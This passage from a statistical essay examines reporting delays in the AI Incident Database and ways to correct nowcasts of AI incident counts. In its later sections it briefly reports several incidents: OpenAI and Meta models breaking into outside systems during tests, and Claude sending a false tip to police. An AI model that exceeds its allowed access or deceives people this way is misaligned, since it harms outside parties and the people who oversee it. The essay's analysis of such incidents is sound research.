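The paper states that its delay model assumes delays are independent of severity. It lists two checks alongside this assumption: the log-normal curve fitted better than the alternatives, and 87–94% of the delays were usable. Neither check compares severe incidents with mild ones, so the assumption remains untested. It is also doubtful, because news outlets usually report a fatal crash at once but may never report a scraped bumper.

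The authors had a severity rating for each car incident, but it would not have allowed much of a test. Of the incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor and three substantial. None was in the top category, even though the data include fatal crashes from 2016 and 2018. The authors explain that the rating comes from a field about national security and probably reflects regulatory or social impact more than physical harm. A fair test would require rating the injuries and comparing reporting delays between the groups.

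### The comparison with California

At the time of the study, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* rule required companies to report, within ten days, any collision on a public road that involved one of their self-driving test vehicles and caused damage, injury or death. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) publishes these reports. Abraham and colleagues used them as the closest available approximation to the truth, because companies have to file them whether or not journalists cover the collision.

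In the period the authors compared, the DMV recorded 0 to 22 collisions a month and AIID had 0 to 4 incidents. To see whether the two series rise and fall together, the authors calculated Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if they move in perfect proportion, 0 if there is no linear relationship and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. The correlation was 0.123, so a linear relationship with one series accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123² ≈ 0.015).

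They then shifted the AIID series by up to six months in each direction and recalculated the correlation each time. If crashes reached AIID two months late, the correlation should be higher after a two-month shift. It did peak there, at 0.199, but with 85 months of data it would need to exceed about 0.21 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It was also the highest of 13 correlations, so chance may well have inflated it.

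No shift produced a significant match, so the authors conclude that delay is not the main reason for the mismatch. They are probably right, but this test doesn't support their conclusion.

The paper's appendix describes the car series as based on incident dates, and that series has the same maximum, four incidents a month, as the one in the comparison. When a series is based on incident dates, late reporting leaves incidents missing from recent months but doesn't move any to a later month, so shifting the series can't undo the effects of the delay. The shift test would make sense if AIID's series instead counted incidents in the month someone reported them.

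There are better reasons to think that delay plays a small part. About two thirds of the months from January 2019 to February 2025 were at least two years old when the period ended. An estimated 93% of reports, based on the fitted curve, are published within two years of the incident, so publication delay could have removed only a few incidents from the counts for those months.

The two series also count different things. AIID's car incidents come from many places and include crashes of Teslas under human supervision, a navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires, and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its technology. None of these belongs in a list of collisions involving Californian test vehicles. AIID also has only a selection of the incidents that do belong. Its editor, Daniel Atherton, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that journalists cover only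 some incidents and people submit only some of those to the database.

### How good could the match have been?

AIID has so few car incidents that even a perfectly fair selection would not match California's counts closely. On the list published by the California DMV (2026), collisions average about nine a month, with a standard deviation of about five. AIID averaged about 0.8 car incidents a month between December 2020 and November 2024, or about 9% as many. If it had recorded a random 9% of the collisions, with no delay and no preference for dramatic crashes, the expected correlation would be roughly

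$$\sqrt{\frac{pV}{m+pV}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 25}{9 + 0.09 \times 25}} \approx 0.45$$

where $p$ is the share recorded, $m$ the monthly average and $V$ the variance. The rest of the variation is chance.

The fair benchmark is therefore a correlation of about 0.45 rather than 1. If we treat the months as independent, the 95% range for the observed correlation is about −0.09 to 0.33. That whole range is below 0.45, so AIID still does worse than a random sample would.

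The paper also gives the length of the comparison period as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74. Eighty-five months from January 2019 would end in January 2026, eleven months after the car data stop. The number of collision reports also fits 85 months better. The paper counts 793, and the California DMV had received 915 by 9 January 2026. More than 110 of those concern collisions after February 2025, so a total of 793 for the shorter period would leave almost none for the years before 2019. If the extra eleven months entered the AIID series as zeros, they would have made the match look worse, but the effect on the correlation is probably modest because California's counts in those months were only slightly above average.

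### Agreement about phases

The authors also assigned each month a phase, separately for each series. The rules depend on how many standard deviations the month's count is from the average and on whether counts have been rising over three months. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months.

Some agreement would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, given how often each series uses each phase. Here chance alone would produce 9.7%:

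$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.062$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The kappa here is 0.062, so knowing the AIID phase barely helps in guessing the DMV phase.

However, the scoring made high agreement impossible. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules label such months "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV series never received that label, so the two could agree in at most 39 months (46%), which limits kappa to about 0.4. They agreed in 13.

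The phases are also sensitive to the thresholds that separate them. Raising the upper threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations moves 26 of AIID's 128 months from "endemic and unmitigated" to "endemic and mitigated". The paper gives the threshold as 0.3, but its phase totals match a threshold of at least 0.5.

The Cruise crash in October 2023 provides a more informative comparison than either statistic. The company suspended its operations, and its collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In AIID, car incidents were slightly higher in the six months after the crash than in the six months before, which the authors attribute to heavy media coverage. Waiting longer for late reports would not have made AIID show the fall.

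California's data also have gaps. Until April 2026, the rules required collision reports only for vehicles under a testing permit, but companies with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, reported crashes to the DMV anyway, according to the California State Assembly. The mileage figures are less complete. The authors divided AIID's 39 incidents by 23.4 million test miles to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, and found a downward trend that was not statistically significant. The Assembly reports that Waymo, the one company operating with a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. A rate based only on test miles could therefore miss much of the growth in driving. The authors' rate also includes incidents from outside California, as they acknowledge.

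### What the deepfake result owes to the correction

Deepfakes have no equivalent of the DMV reports, so the paper could check only whether its result held when the method changed. After adjusting for attention and for the popularity of deepfake tools, it reports that the level jumped in March 2022 and averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean over the 43 months from then through September 2025.

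Delay has almost no influence on this finding. The authors point out that the four corrected months make up less than 10% of the 43, and that the result holds without them. The March 2022 jump would have appeared even with a poor delay correction or none.

Delay matters more in a finer breakdown that the authors ran as a check. It treats February to September 2025 as a separate period, in which the adjusted level dropped from 0.69 standard deviations above the mean to 0.05. The number of incidents rose from 6.7 to 13.2 a month, but the measure of tool popularity rose faster. Half of this eight-month period lies inside the correction window, and AIID was probably still missing incidents from all of it. Adding them would make the drop smaller, and the authors leave open whether the drop is real.

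### Caveats and changing delays

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe the work as exploratory and say it describes patterns of reporting, not true incident rates. They warn that their limit on the correction will leave recent counts too low if the true delays have a longer tail than the observed ones. In a system that updates continuously, a few artificially low months could also make a growing problem appear to have eased. They suggest treating a decline as real only after it has lasted for a set minimum time.

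They conclude that statistical methods applied to AIID alone are not enough and that experts should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. For example, they read the car incidents themselves and identified Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the points when the risk changed. This is a sensible way to use the database, but it isn't a blind test, because they also had California's data. McGregor (2026), AIID's founder and one of the authors, summed up the project at a workshop in May 2026. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* concludes that nowcasting is possible, "But also super hard".

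The authors call for delay models that can change over time to account for changes in editing and regulation. Their own model uses one fixed pattern of delays for each type of incident (for deepfakes, one pattern for everything after 2021). A fixed pattern can't describe editorial changes such as AIID adding older car incidents in batches.

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) replaced the ten-day rule with an initial five-day report, followed by updates and monthly reports, and extended the reporting duty to vehicles in commercial service. Anyone who repeats the comparison with newer data will have to treat collisions before and after that date separately.

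## Why reporting delays are not independent for AI incidents

A change like California's new deadline matters because every correction described so far applies the delays of older incidents to newer ones. If recent incidents reach the database faster than older ones did, the correction underestimates the fraction already reported, and the corrected count is too high. If they arrive more slowly, the corrected count is too low. AI incident counts are prone to both errors, often for reasons connected to the number or severity of incidents.

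### What the assumptions require

The exact assumption depends on whether the analyst can see the incidents that are still waiting. Take a researcher who follows a public list of collisions until the AI Incident Database (AIID) records each one. Let $D$ be a collision's reporting delay and $X$ the time from the collision until the researcher stops following it. Independent censoring means that

$$P(D = d \mid D \ge d,\ X \ge d) = P(D = d \mid D \ge d)$$

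The right-hand side is the chance that a collision enters the database at delay $d$ if it hasn't entered earlier. The left-hand side is the same chance among collisions that the researcher is still following at that delay. If the researcher stops following every collision on the same date, $X$ is the collision's age on that date, so the two sides are equal only if old and recent collisions have the same distribution of delays. If some collisions drop off the list earlier, perhaps because a company withdraws its reports, they must also have had the same chance of entering the database later as the rest.

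Most AI incidents become visible only when they enter the database, and the assumption for them is quasi-independence. Write $n_{u,d}$ for the number of incidents from month $u$ with delay $d$, and $c$ for the month of the snapshot. In every filled cell of the reporting table, the expected count must be a number for the row times a number for the column:

$$E[n_{u,d}] = a_u\, p_d \qquad \text{for } u + d \le c$$

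Here $a_u$ is the number of incidents in month $u$ and $p_d$ is the share of incidents with delay $d$. The invented table fits this exactly, because each month has twice as many incidents with no delay as with a delay of one month: 40 and 20 in January, 48 and 24 in February, and 56 and 28 in March.

Estimating the delays of past incidents requires only this. Correcting April requires more, because $p_d$ must also be the same in the empty cells.

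Differences in reporting delay between incidents don't distort the corrected counts as long as every month has the same mix of quickly and slowly reported incidents. The correction can't handle a change in that mix, in the rules for reporting, in how the database collects its entries, or in how thoroughly people search for past incidents.

### Severity and publicity

Abraham and colleagues assumed that delay does not depend on severity. This is doubtful, but even if delay does depend on severity, a correction can still work if the proportion of severe incidents stays the same.

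Suppose that half of all incidents are prominent and half are obscure. The database records 80% of the prominent ones in the month they happen and 20% of the obscure ones. The overall fraction is

$$F(0) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

Then the mix shifts to 80% prominent. Out of 100 incidents, the database records 64 prominent and 4 obscure ones in the first month, 68 in total. Dividing by the old fraction of 50% gives an estimate of 136, which is 36 too high. A shift towards obscure incidents makes the estimate too low.

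| Share of incidents that are prominent | True number | Recorded in the first month | "Corrected" number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 32 | 64 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 100 | 68 | 136 |

The mix of incidents could plausibly shift toward longer or shorter reporting delays. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harm. As lenders and benefit offices around the world adopt AI, more of the harm may be slow, which would make corrected counts too low. After a famous case, journalists looking for similar stories may immediately publish a minor incident that would otherwise have waited for months, making the corrected count for that category too high.

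To check for a shift in the mix of incidents, an analyst has to compare the newest records with those from earlier months at the same age. Even when the true mix is half and half, 40 of the 50 records that arrive in the first month are of prominent incidents, because many obscure ones have not been recorded yet. So 80% of the first records were prominent in earlier months, compared with 64 out of 68, or 94%, after the shift.

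### Reporting deadlines

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents within a fixed time. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, New York will require large developers to report within 72 hours, and a similar law will take effect in Illinois. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act sets a general limit of 15 days for high-risk systems and shorter limits for some cases, including deaths. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

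A rule that speeds up reporting makes the usual correction too large. For example, a rule might require companies to publish a report within days of any incident that occurs on or after 1 April. If 80% of April's incidents then enter the database by the end of the month, the 64 incidents in the invented table imply a true total of 80. An analyst who divides by the old fraction of 0.5 gets 128. Since March had 112 incidents, the analyst reports a rise of 14% when the number fell by 29%.

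The real laws should have a smaller effect on public databases. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the California and New York laws apply to a few developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. Neither law requires anyone to publish the reports, and the EU authorities don't have to share theirs.

Even a well-known incident can fall outside reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says OpenAI told the EU authorities about the incident, but California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the EU rules may not cover the internal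 model that carried out most of the breach.

These deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) separates the time of an event from the times of its detection and notification. Its example is a false tip about an unsolved murder that Anthropic's model Claude sent to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic detected the tip in late September. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the other dates: Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the company published its report on 9 October, 83 days after the incident. A 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the roughly two weeks between detection and publication.

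Rules can also lengthen delays. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, argue that a voluntary system meant for learning won't work if companies fear their reports will lead to fines. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think New York's law gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. If a company keeps quiet until a journalist finds the story, the delay grows and the corrected count is too low.

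An analyst should therefore treat the date of any new rule as a possible break in reporting delays, without assuming that they became shorter or longer. October 2026 is another possible break. According to Hoefer, a White House task force told developers that month to disclose incidents involving their models immediately, and three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on handling such incidents.

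### Automated collection

Software can shorten the delay between a news report and a database entry. Meta disclosed on 5 August 2026 that one of its models had gained access to another organisation's systems during testing, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The OECD's automated monitor, AIM, lists the case under 6 August and would have added it within days at its usual speed. The Kechi police case took nearly four years to appear in AIID.

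If AIID started collecting reports automatically, it would record more of each new month's incidents immediately, so the old fraction would be too low for those incidents, as with the imaginary rule on publication. The software would also pick up older incidents that had not yet been recorded, which would make the error worse.

In the invented example, the database was still missing 56 of March's incidents at the start of April, 24 of February's and 10 of January's. Suppose new software finds all of them during April and also records 64 of that month's 80 incidents. The reporting table at the end of April is then:

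| Month of incident | Delay 0 | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| February | 48 | 24 | 24 | |
| March | 56 | 56 | | |
| April | 64 | | | |

Although the real delays are getting shorter, the backwards calculation treats the newly found incidents as evidence of slow reporting, so the measured delays get longer and $F(0)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.41. April's estimate becomes 156, almost twice the true count of 80. March's becomes 161, even though all 112 of its incidents are already in the database.

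Automation can also create duplicates. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) are two AIM entries for what appears to be the same incident. Such pairs further inflate the newest counts until someone merges them.

### Look-back entries

Searching for old incidents has a similar effect, even if the database's normal speed never changes. In the original table, if a volunteer goes through old court records in April and adds 30 forgotten incidents from January, January's count at a delay of three months rises from 10 to 40, and its total from 80 to 110.

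January is the only month old enough to show a three-month delay, so the estimated share of incidents that take that long jumps from 10/80 to 40/110. The rest of the backwards calculation is unchanged:

$$F(0) = \tfrac{70}{110} \times \tfrac{6}{7} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0.364, \qquad \hat N_{\text{April}} = \frac{64}{0.364} = 176$$

April's estimate has risen from 128 to 176 without any new April incidents. February's has risen from 96 to 132 and March's from 112 to 154.

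If nobody searches the court records for the later months, the final counts will be 110, 96, 112 and 128, a rise of 16% from January to April, whereas the corrected series shows a rise of 60%. The April estimate of 176 would be right only if someone later searched that month's records as thoroughly and found proportionally as many forgotten cases. A nowcast that includes look-back entries is therefore partly a forecast of how much searching people will do.

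Stopping regular searches can also bias recent counts downwards. If a database was regularly updated through searches in its early years but no longer is, its coverage of recent incidents will never be as complete as its coverage of old ones. An analyst who compares raw yearly totals would mistake the fall in searching for a fall in incidents. A delay correction would add the missing recent incidents to the estimate, but only by predicting database entries that nobody is going to make.

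### One disclosure leads to others

In the summer of 2026, a single case set off a series of searches. The breach of Hugging Face happened around the weekend of 11 July, according to Tom's Hardware, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted the company to start reviewing its own tests on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, which it disclosed on 30 July. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August and disclosed in September.

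Google's incidents became known later. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they happened in May and that Google confirmed them on 18 September.

| Incident | Date of incident | Date of company's disclosure | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | around 11 July | 21 July | about 10 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
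| Google | May | 18 September | about 4 months |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | September | 7 to 9 months |

These gaps end at disclosure, so the reporting delay for any database is at least as long. They also depend on which day counts as the start. The Next Web reports that, according to OpenAI's later technical report, a team at the company noticed its models reaching the internet in late May. An editor who dated the incident from then would get a gap of seven or eight weeks instead of ten days.

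Anthropic disclosed all three incidents that it found in its first search on 30 July, so the delay of each is the number of days between the incident and that date. An incident one month older has a delay one month longer, regardless of how long news of such an incident normally takes to spread. The incident date therefore completely determines the delay, which is an extreme violation of quasi-independence.

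The direction of the bias depends on when the analyst takes the snapshot. At the end of June 2026, no database could have contained these incidents, and an analyst could not have predicted the search from delays measured on earlier cases. Corrected counts for the first half of the year would therefore have been too low. A snapshot from October includes the same incidents with very long reporting delays, which raises the corrections for August and September. Those corrections will be too high if companies now find and disclose such cases sooner.

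There is some reason to think reporting delays will shorten. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes OpenAI's September pledge to disclose incidents more systematically. But the Philadelphia tip, with its 83-day delay, shows that delays still occur.

The cases are also not independent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discloses its failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same ones. If that works, one company's announcement will regularly lead several others to find and report a batch of old incidents. The three incidents from Anthropic's first search are then closer to one observation about delay than to three, and a formula that treats them as independent makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

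### Secrecy, lawsuits and editors' time

A company can delay disclosing an incident that nobody outside the company has noticed. Irregular, a firm that tests models for several AI developers, told Sabin that it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed its incidents about seven weeks later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the July breach itself and published an account on 16 July, before OpenAI said anything.

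If more incidents happen inside companies, where only the company can see them, delays lengthen and corrected counts are too low. Greater openness shortens delays and makes corrected counts too high. An incident that stays secret forever doesn't affect the delay estimate. The Next Web mentions a possible example, an incident that Anthropic redacted from a published risk report.

A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to delay reporting an incident because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help the plaintiff. Legal proceedings can also reveal an incident, as the indictment did in the Zürich case. In both situations, the reporting delay depends on the timing of the legal proceedings.

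If a growing share of incidents surfaced only through the courts, recent delays would be longer than past ones and the corrected count would be too low. When many old claims reach court together, they enter the database like look-back entries and push up the estimates for recent months.

**Editors' time.** AIID's few editors already add some incidents late, as Atherton has described, and the delays may grow when there are more incidents. Suppose April had 256 incidents, twice as many as in the original example, and the editors still had time to enter only 64 that month. The fraction entered that month is then 0.25, but the correction divides 64 by 0.5, which gives 128, half the true number.

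The bias reverses when the editors catch up. The late April incidents then enter the table as long delays, and the estimates for the following months are too high. A surge can therefore show up late in the corrected series and appear to continue after it has ended.

### Failures that the data can reveal

Analysts can test quasi-independence because every incident in the database has both a date and a delay. Plotting delay against incident date is not a valid test, because truncation makes delays appear to shrink over time even when they haven't changed.

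Tsai (1990), in *Testing the Assumption of Independence of Truncation Time and Failure Time*, avoids this by comparing incidents two at a time and using only fair pairs. A pair is fair if each incident could have had the other's delay and still have been in the data. Write $t_i$ for the age of incident $i$ on the snapshot date and $d_i$ for its delay. The condition is

$$\max(d_i, d_j) \le \min(t_i, t_j)$$

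At the end of April, a January incident with a delay of two months and a February incident with a delay of one month form a fair pair. A January incident with a delay of three months can't form a fair pair with any February incident, because a February incident with a delay that long would not have been reported yet.

Among the fair pairs, the test compares how often the older incident has the longer delay with how often it has the shorter one. For January and February in the original table, leaving out ties, the older incident has the longer delay in

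$$20 \times 48 + 10 \times (48 + 24) = 1680$$

pairs, and the shorter delay in

$$24 \times 40 + 12 \times (40 + 20) = 1680$$

pairs. The two numbers are equal, as quasi-independence predicts. Dividing the difference by the number of fair pairs gives a version of Kendall's tau that allows for truncation. A value well above zero means that delays have become shorter, and a value well below zero that they have become longer.

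The test can't detect the worst errors above when they first occur. In the example of the new publication rule, all 64 recorded April incidents have a delay of zero. They form fair pairs only with other zero-delay incidents, so every pair is a tie. In the look-back example, the 30 forgotten January incidents have a delay of three months. No other month is old enough to have incidents with that delay, so the 30 form no fair pairs with incidents from other months. An analyst running the test at the end of April would find perfect quasi-independence in both tables, even though the April estimates were 60% and 38% too high.

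Both errors are visible with one more month of data. Suppose half of the 16 missing incidents under the new rule arrive in May. Of the 72 April incidents that arrived within a month, 8 then have a one-month delay, or 11%. For the older months, the figure is 72 out of 216, or 33%. The gap is about 3.6 times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance. In four out of five untied fair pairs between April and the older months, the older incident has the longer delay. The effect of the look-back is just as clear, since 36% of January's incidents have a three-month delay, compared with only 12.5% of February's.

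In a category with a tenth as many incidents, the same difference of 11% against 33% would be only about 1.2 times its standard error, and most analysts would dismiss it. Finding no significant difference in a few dozen self-driving car crashes is therefore very weak evidence that the delays are stable.

The test is also designed to detect a steady trend. If delays lengthened in spring because of a backlog and shortened in autumn after new editors joined, the two changes could cancel out and leave tau near zero. Because the test treats incidents as separate observations, a single batch of look-back entries added in one afternoon can produce a strong result.

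It helps to look at the table as well. An analyst can compare each filled cell with the count that quasi-independence predicts, $a_u p_d$, and see where the differences lie:

- A look-back on one month's incidents leaves a single swollen cell.
- A database that clears its backlog leaves a diagonal of high counts.
- A rule that applies to incidents from a certain date changes every row from that month onwards.

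These patterns suggest where to look, and the database's own announcements can often confirm the cause.

### Failures that the data cannot reveal

No test of the reporting table can establish how complete the newest month is. The table would look the same if April had the original 128 incidents, 80 incidents reported faster under a new rule, or 256 incidents reported more slowly by overworked editors. To choose among these explanations, the analyst has to know something about the rules, the editors or the world, or wait.

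An analyst can't tell from a one-year table whether companies have become more secretive and some of this year's incidents will take three years to surface instead of one.

If individual cases disappear before follow-up ends, nobody can test whether the reporting delay is independent of the time of disappearance, because the data show only whichever came first, the entry or the disappearance. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that however strongly the two times depend on each other, an explanation in which they are independent fits the observed data exactly. When every case is instead followed until the same final date, an analyst can still compare old and recent cases at the same age.

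Suppose that three of the ten collisions on the regulator's list left observation at month 2 because company lawyers had withdrawn the reports. Those collisions may be unusually likely to stay out of the news, or the withdrawal may attract journalists. The true share recorded by month 3 could be from 30% to 60%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 36% in every case. A longer list with the same proportions would reduce the statistical error around 36% but would not narrow the range from 30% to 60%. To narrow that range, the researcher would have to find out what happened to the withdrawn collisions.

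## Adjusting the correction when delays are not independent

An analyst who knows why reporting delays differ can often adjust the correction to account for the cause. Each remedy in the table addresses one kind of dependence and does little for the others.

| Why delays differ | Remedy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of incident types shifts | A separate reported fraction for each type | A type that doesn't depend on later coverage | Some types have very few incidents |
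| A rule covers incidents from a certain date | A delay model with a break at that date | A month or more of later reports | The newest month has no information about the break |
| Editors speed up or slow down | A delay model in which slow months count as shorter | Entries of older incidents in the same month | Editors treat old and new incidents differently |
| Delays drift for unknown reasons | Estimates from recent months only | Many incidents a month | Recent months can't show long delays |
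| Someone adds old incidents in a batch | Separate treatment of the batch | A label on each batch entry | The search also finds incidents that were about to arrive anyway |
| Followed cases drop out for recorded reasons | Weights for the cases that remain | The reasons, for every case | Other reasons also matter |
| Followed cases drop out for unrecorded reasons | A copula with a range of assumed strengths | A plausible range | The data can't check the range |

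### Separate fractions for each type

In the example of prominent and obscure incidents, the database recorded 64 of 80 prominent incidents and 4 of 20 obscure ones in the first month, and the old overall fraction turned these 68 records into an estimate of 136. Dividing each type by its own fraction gives the right answer:

$$\hat N = \sum_g \frac{C_g}{F_g(d)} = \frac{64}{0.8} + \frac{4}{0.2} = 80 + 20 = 100$$

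Here $C_g$ is the number of recorded incidents of type $g$. The drawback is that the estimate relies heavily on a few records. The formula for chance error gives a variance of 20 for the prominent incidents and 80 for the obscure ones, so the four obscure records account for four fifths of the variance.

Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin (2023), in *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting*, reach the same calculation by treating the claims reported so far as a sample from all claims. They weight each one by $1/\pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that a claim like it would have been reported by now. A prominent incident with a probability of 0.8 then counts as 1.25 incidents, and an obscure one with a probability of 0.2 counts as five. The chain ladder is the special case in which the probability depends only on a claim's age. Weighting lets it depend on several features at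 once, such as the country and the kind of harm.

Very small probabilities make the total unstable. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues discuss replacing them with larger ones, which steadies the estimate but tends to make it too low. If no obscure incidents have entered yet, there are none to weight, so the estimate for that type is zero.

An incident's type also must not change as coverage accumulates. Suppose an analyst calls an incident prominent once it has five articles, and 16 of the 64 prominent incidents are too new to have that many. Those 16 are then divided by 0.2 instead of 0.8, and the estimate becomes 48/0.8 + 20/0.2 = 160, which is worse than making no distinction. Whether someone died is a safer criterion than the number of articles.

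Hiabu and colleagues used simulated insurance data to test whether including the type of claim improves estimates of unreported claims. In one scenario, with about 24,000 claims in each dataset, a slowly reported type of claim became rarer over time. The pooled chain ladder's estimate was off by 14% on average, while that of a model that included the type was off by 1%. In another scenario, with about 29,000 claims in each dataset, the mix of types stayed constant and the chain ladder did slightly better, with an error of 0.3% against 1.3%. On real data from a Danish insurer, where the average delay was under two months, both methods had an average error of about 1%. Separating types is therefore worthwhile mainly when the mix is changing.

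AI incident categories are far smaller than these datasets. Suppose a rare type has six incidents with a delay of at most one month, and none of the six took a full month. Read literally, those six incidents imply that no incident of this type is reported a month late. Across all types, one third of the incidents with a delay of at most one month took the full month.

Partial pooling is a compromise between the two figures. If $n_g$ of the type's $R_g$ incidents have the delay in question and $\bar q$ is the share for all types, the compromise is

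$$\tilde q_g = \frac{n_g + k\,\bar q}{R_g + k}, \qquad k = \frac{\bar q(1-\bar q)}{s^2} - 1$$

Using $k$ is like adding $k$ imaginary incidents with average delays. The value of $k$ depends on $s$, the standard deviation of the true shares across types. If $s$ is 10 percentage points, $k$ is about 21.

| Incidents of this type that took a full month | The type's own share | Partially pooled share |
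|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 30 of 60 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The six incidents barely change the estimate, whereas 60 would mostly determine it. This is sensible for a type that resembles the others, but a new kind of harm with very unusual delays will get a poor correction until enough reports have come in. With only three or four types, $s$ is little more than a guess, so it makes sense to try several values.

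### Rules that change the delays

The logistic model of $q_d$ that compared scams with crashes can take a further term for the incident date:

$$\log\frac{q_{u,d}}{1-q_{u,d}} = \alpha_d + \beta x + \gamma z_u$$

Here $z_u$ is 1 for incidents that a new rule covers and 0 for earlier ones.

In the example of the new publication rule, 8 of April's 72 records at the end of May have a one-month delay, so the odds of that delay are 1 to 8. The odds were 1 to 2 for the older months, so the rule has cut them to a quarter.

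The model applies the same cut to the delays that April hasn't had time to show. The old odds of a two-month delay were 1 to 6, which become 1 to 24, and those of a three-month delay were 1 to 7, which become 1 to 28. April's reported fraction at the end of May is then

$$F(1) = \tfrac{24}{25} \times \tfrac{28}{29} = 0.93$$

and the corrected count is 72/0.93, or 78. That is close to the true 80, while the old fraction of 0.75 gives 96. The estimate of $\gamma$ rests on only eight late reports, but even its 95% range puts April between about 75 and 85.

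This remedy isn't available until a month after the first nowcast, because April's first 64 records contain no information about $\gamma$. The model also assumes that the rule changes the odds by the same factor at every delay, which would be wrong if companies filed easy reports faster but took as long as before over difficult ones. Hiabu and colleagues make a similar assumption. In their simulation of a slow type of claim whose reporting changed over time, the chain ladder had an average error of 23%, compared with 5% for their model with date effects.

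In *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay*, Crevecoeur, Antonio and Verbelen (2018) simulated an insurer that introduces an online reporting tool. A chain ladder fitted to all the data overestimated the number of unreported claims by 12% a year after the change and by 7% after 20 months. A delay model with separate settings before and after the launch was within 3% of the true number on both dates. The analyst has to know the date of the change, which is easier to find for a law than for a shift in editors' habits.

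### Months when the editors are slow

A change in editors' speed affects every incident waiting at the time, whatever its date. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2019) includes such calendar effects in the reverse-time shares, with terms for the day of the week and for holidays on the reporting date. These terms clearly improved predictions around the end of the year, when the insurer they studied was closed.

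Holidays suit this approach because their dates are known in advance. April's fraction, calculated backwards, is the chance that an incident does not enter in May, June or July. Calculating it therefore requires the effects for those months, and in April nobody knows how fast the editors will work in July.

Crevecoeur and colleagues avoid this by giving each day its own length. A Sunday, when almost nobody reports a claim, lasts hardly any time at all. If $a_s$ is the length of period $s$ and $G$ is the delay curve measured in these adjusted units, the reported fraction at time $c$ for incidents from period $u$ is

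$$F_u = G\left(\sum_{s=u}^{c} a_s\right), \qquad a_s = e^{\gamma x_s}$$

where $x_s$ describes the period, for example whether an editor was away. The sum includes only periods that have already passed.

For the invented database, the curve $G(x) = 1 - 0.5^x$ matches the fractions for the first three delays. If the editors worked at half speed in April, April counts as half a month, so $x = 0.5$ and the fraction is $1 - 0.5^{0.5}$, or 0.29. Dividing April's 64 records by this fraction gives about 220 incidents instead of 128.

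The older incidents can reveal such a slowdown. By the usual fractions, 80 incidents from February and March were still missing at the start of April, and editors should have added half of them during the month. If they added only 23, the share is 29%, as expected if they worked at half speed. Because 23 is a small number, chance could put the share between 19% and 39%, so the estimate for April could range from about 165 to 340 incidents. The calculation also assumes that editors slowed down equally on old and new incidents. If they dealt with the new ones first, the estimate is too high.

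A reporting table can only partly separate the effects of incident date from those of entry date. In *Replicating and extending chain-ladder*, Pittarello, Hiabu and Villegas (2023) borrow models from the study of mortality, where death rates depend on a person's age, year of birth and the current year. The equivalents for incidents are the delay, the incident month and the entry month. Because the entry month is always the incident month plus the delay, a steady trend across entry months looks the same as a steady trend across incident months combined with one across delays. The analyst needs outside knowledge to choose between them. For example, a law that applies to incidents from 1 April should be modelled as an effect of incident date, and the arrival of new editors as an effect of entry date.

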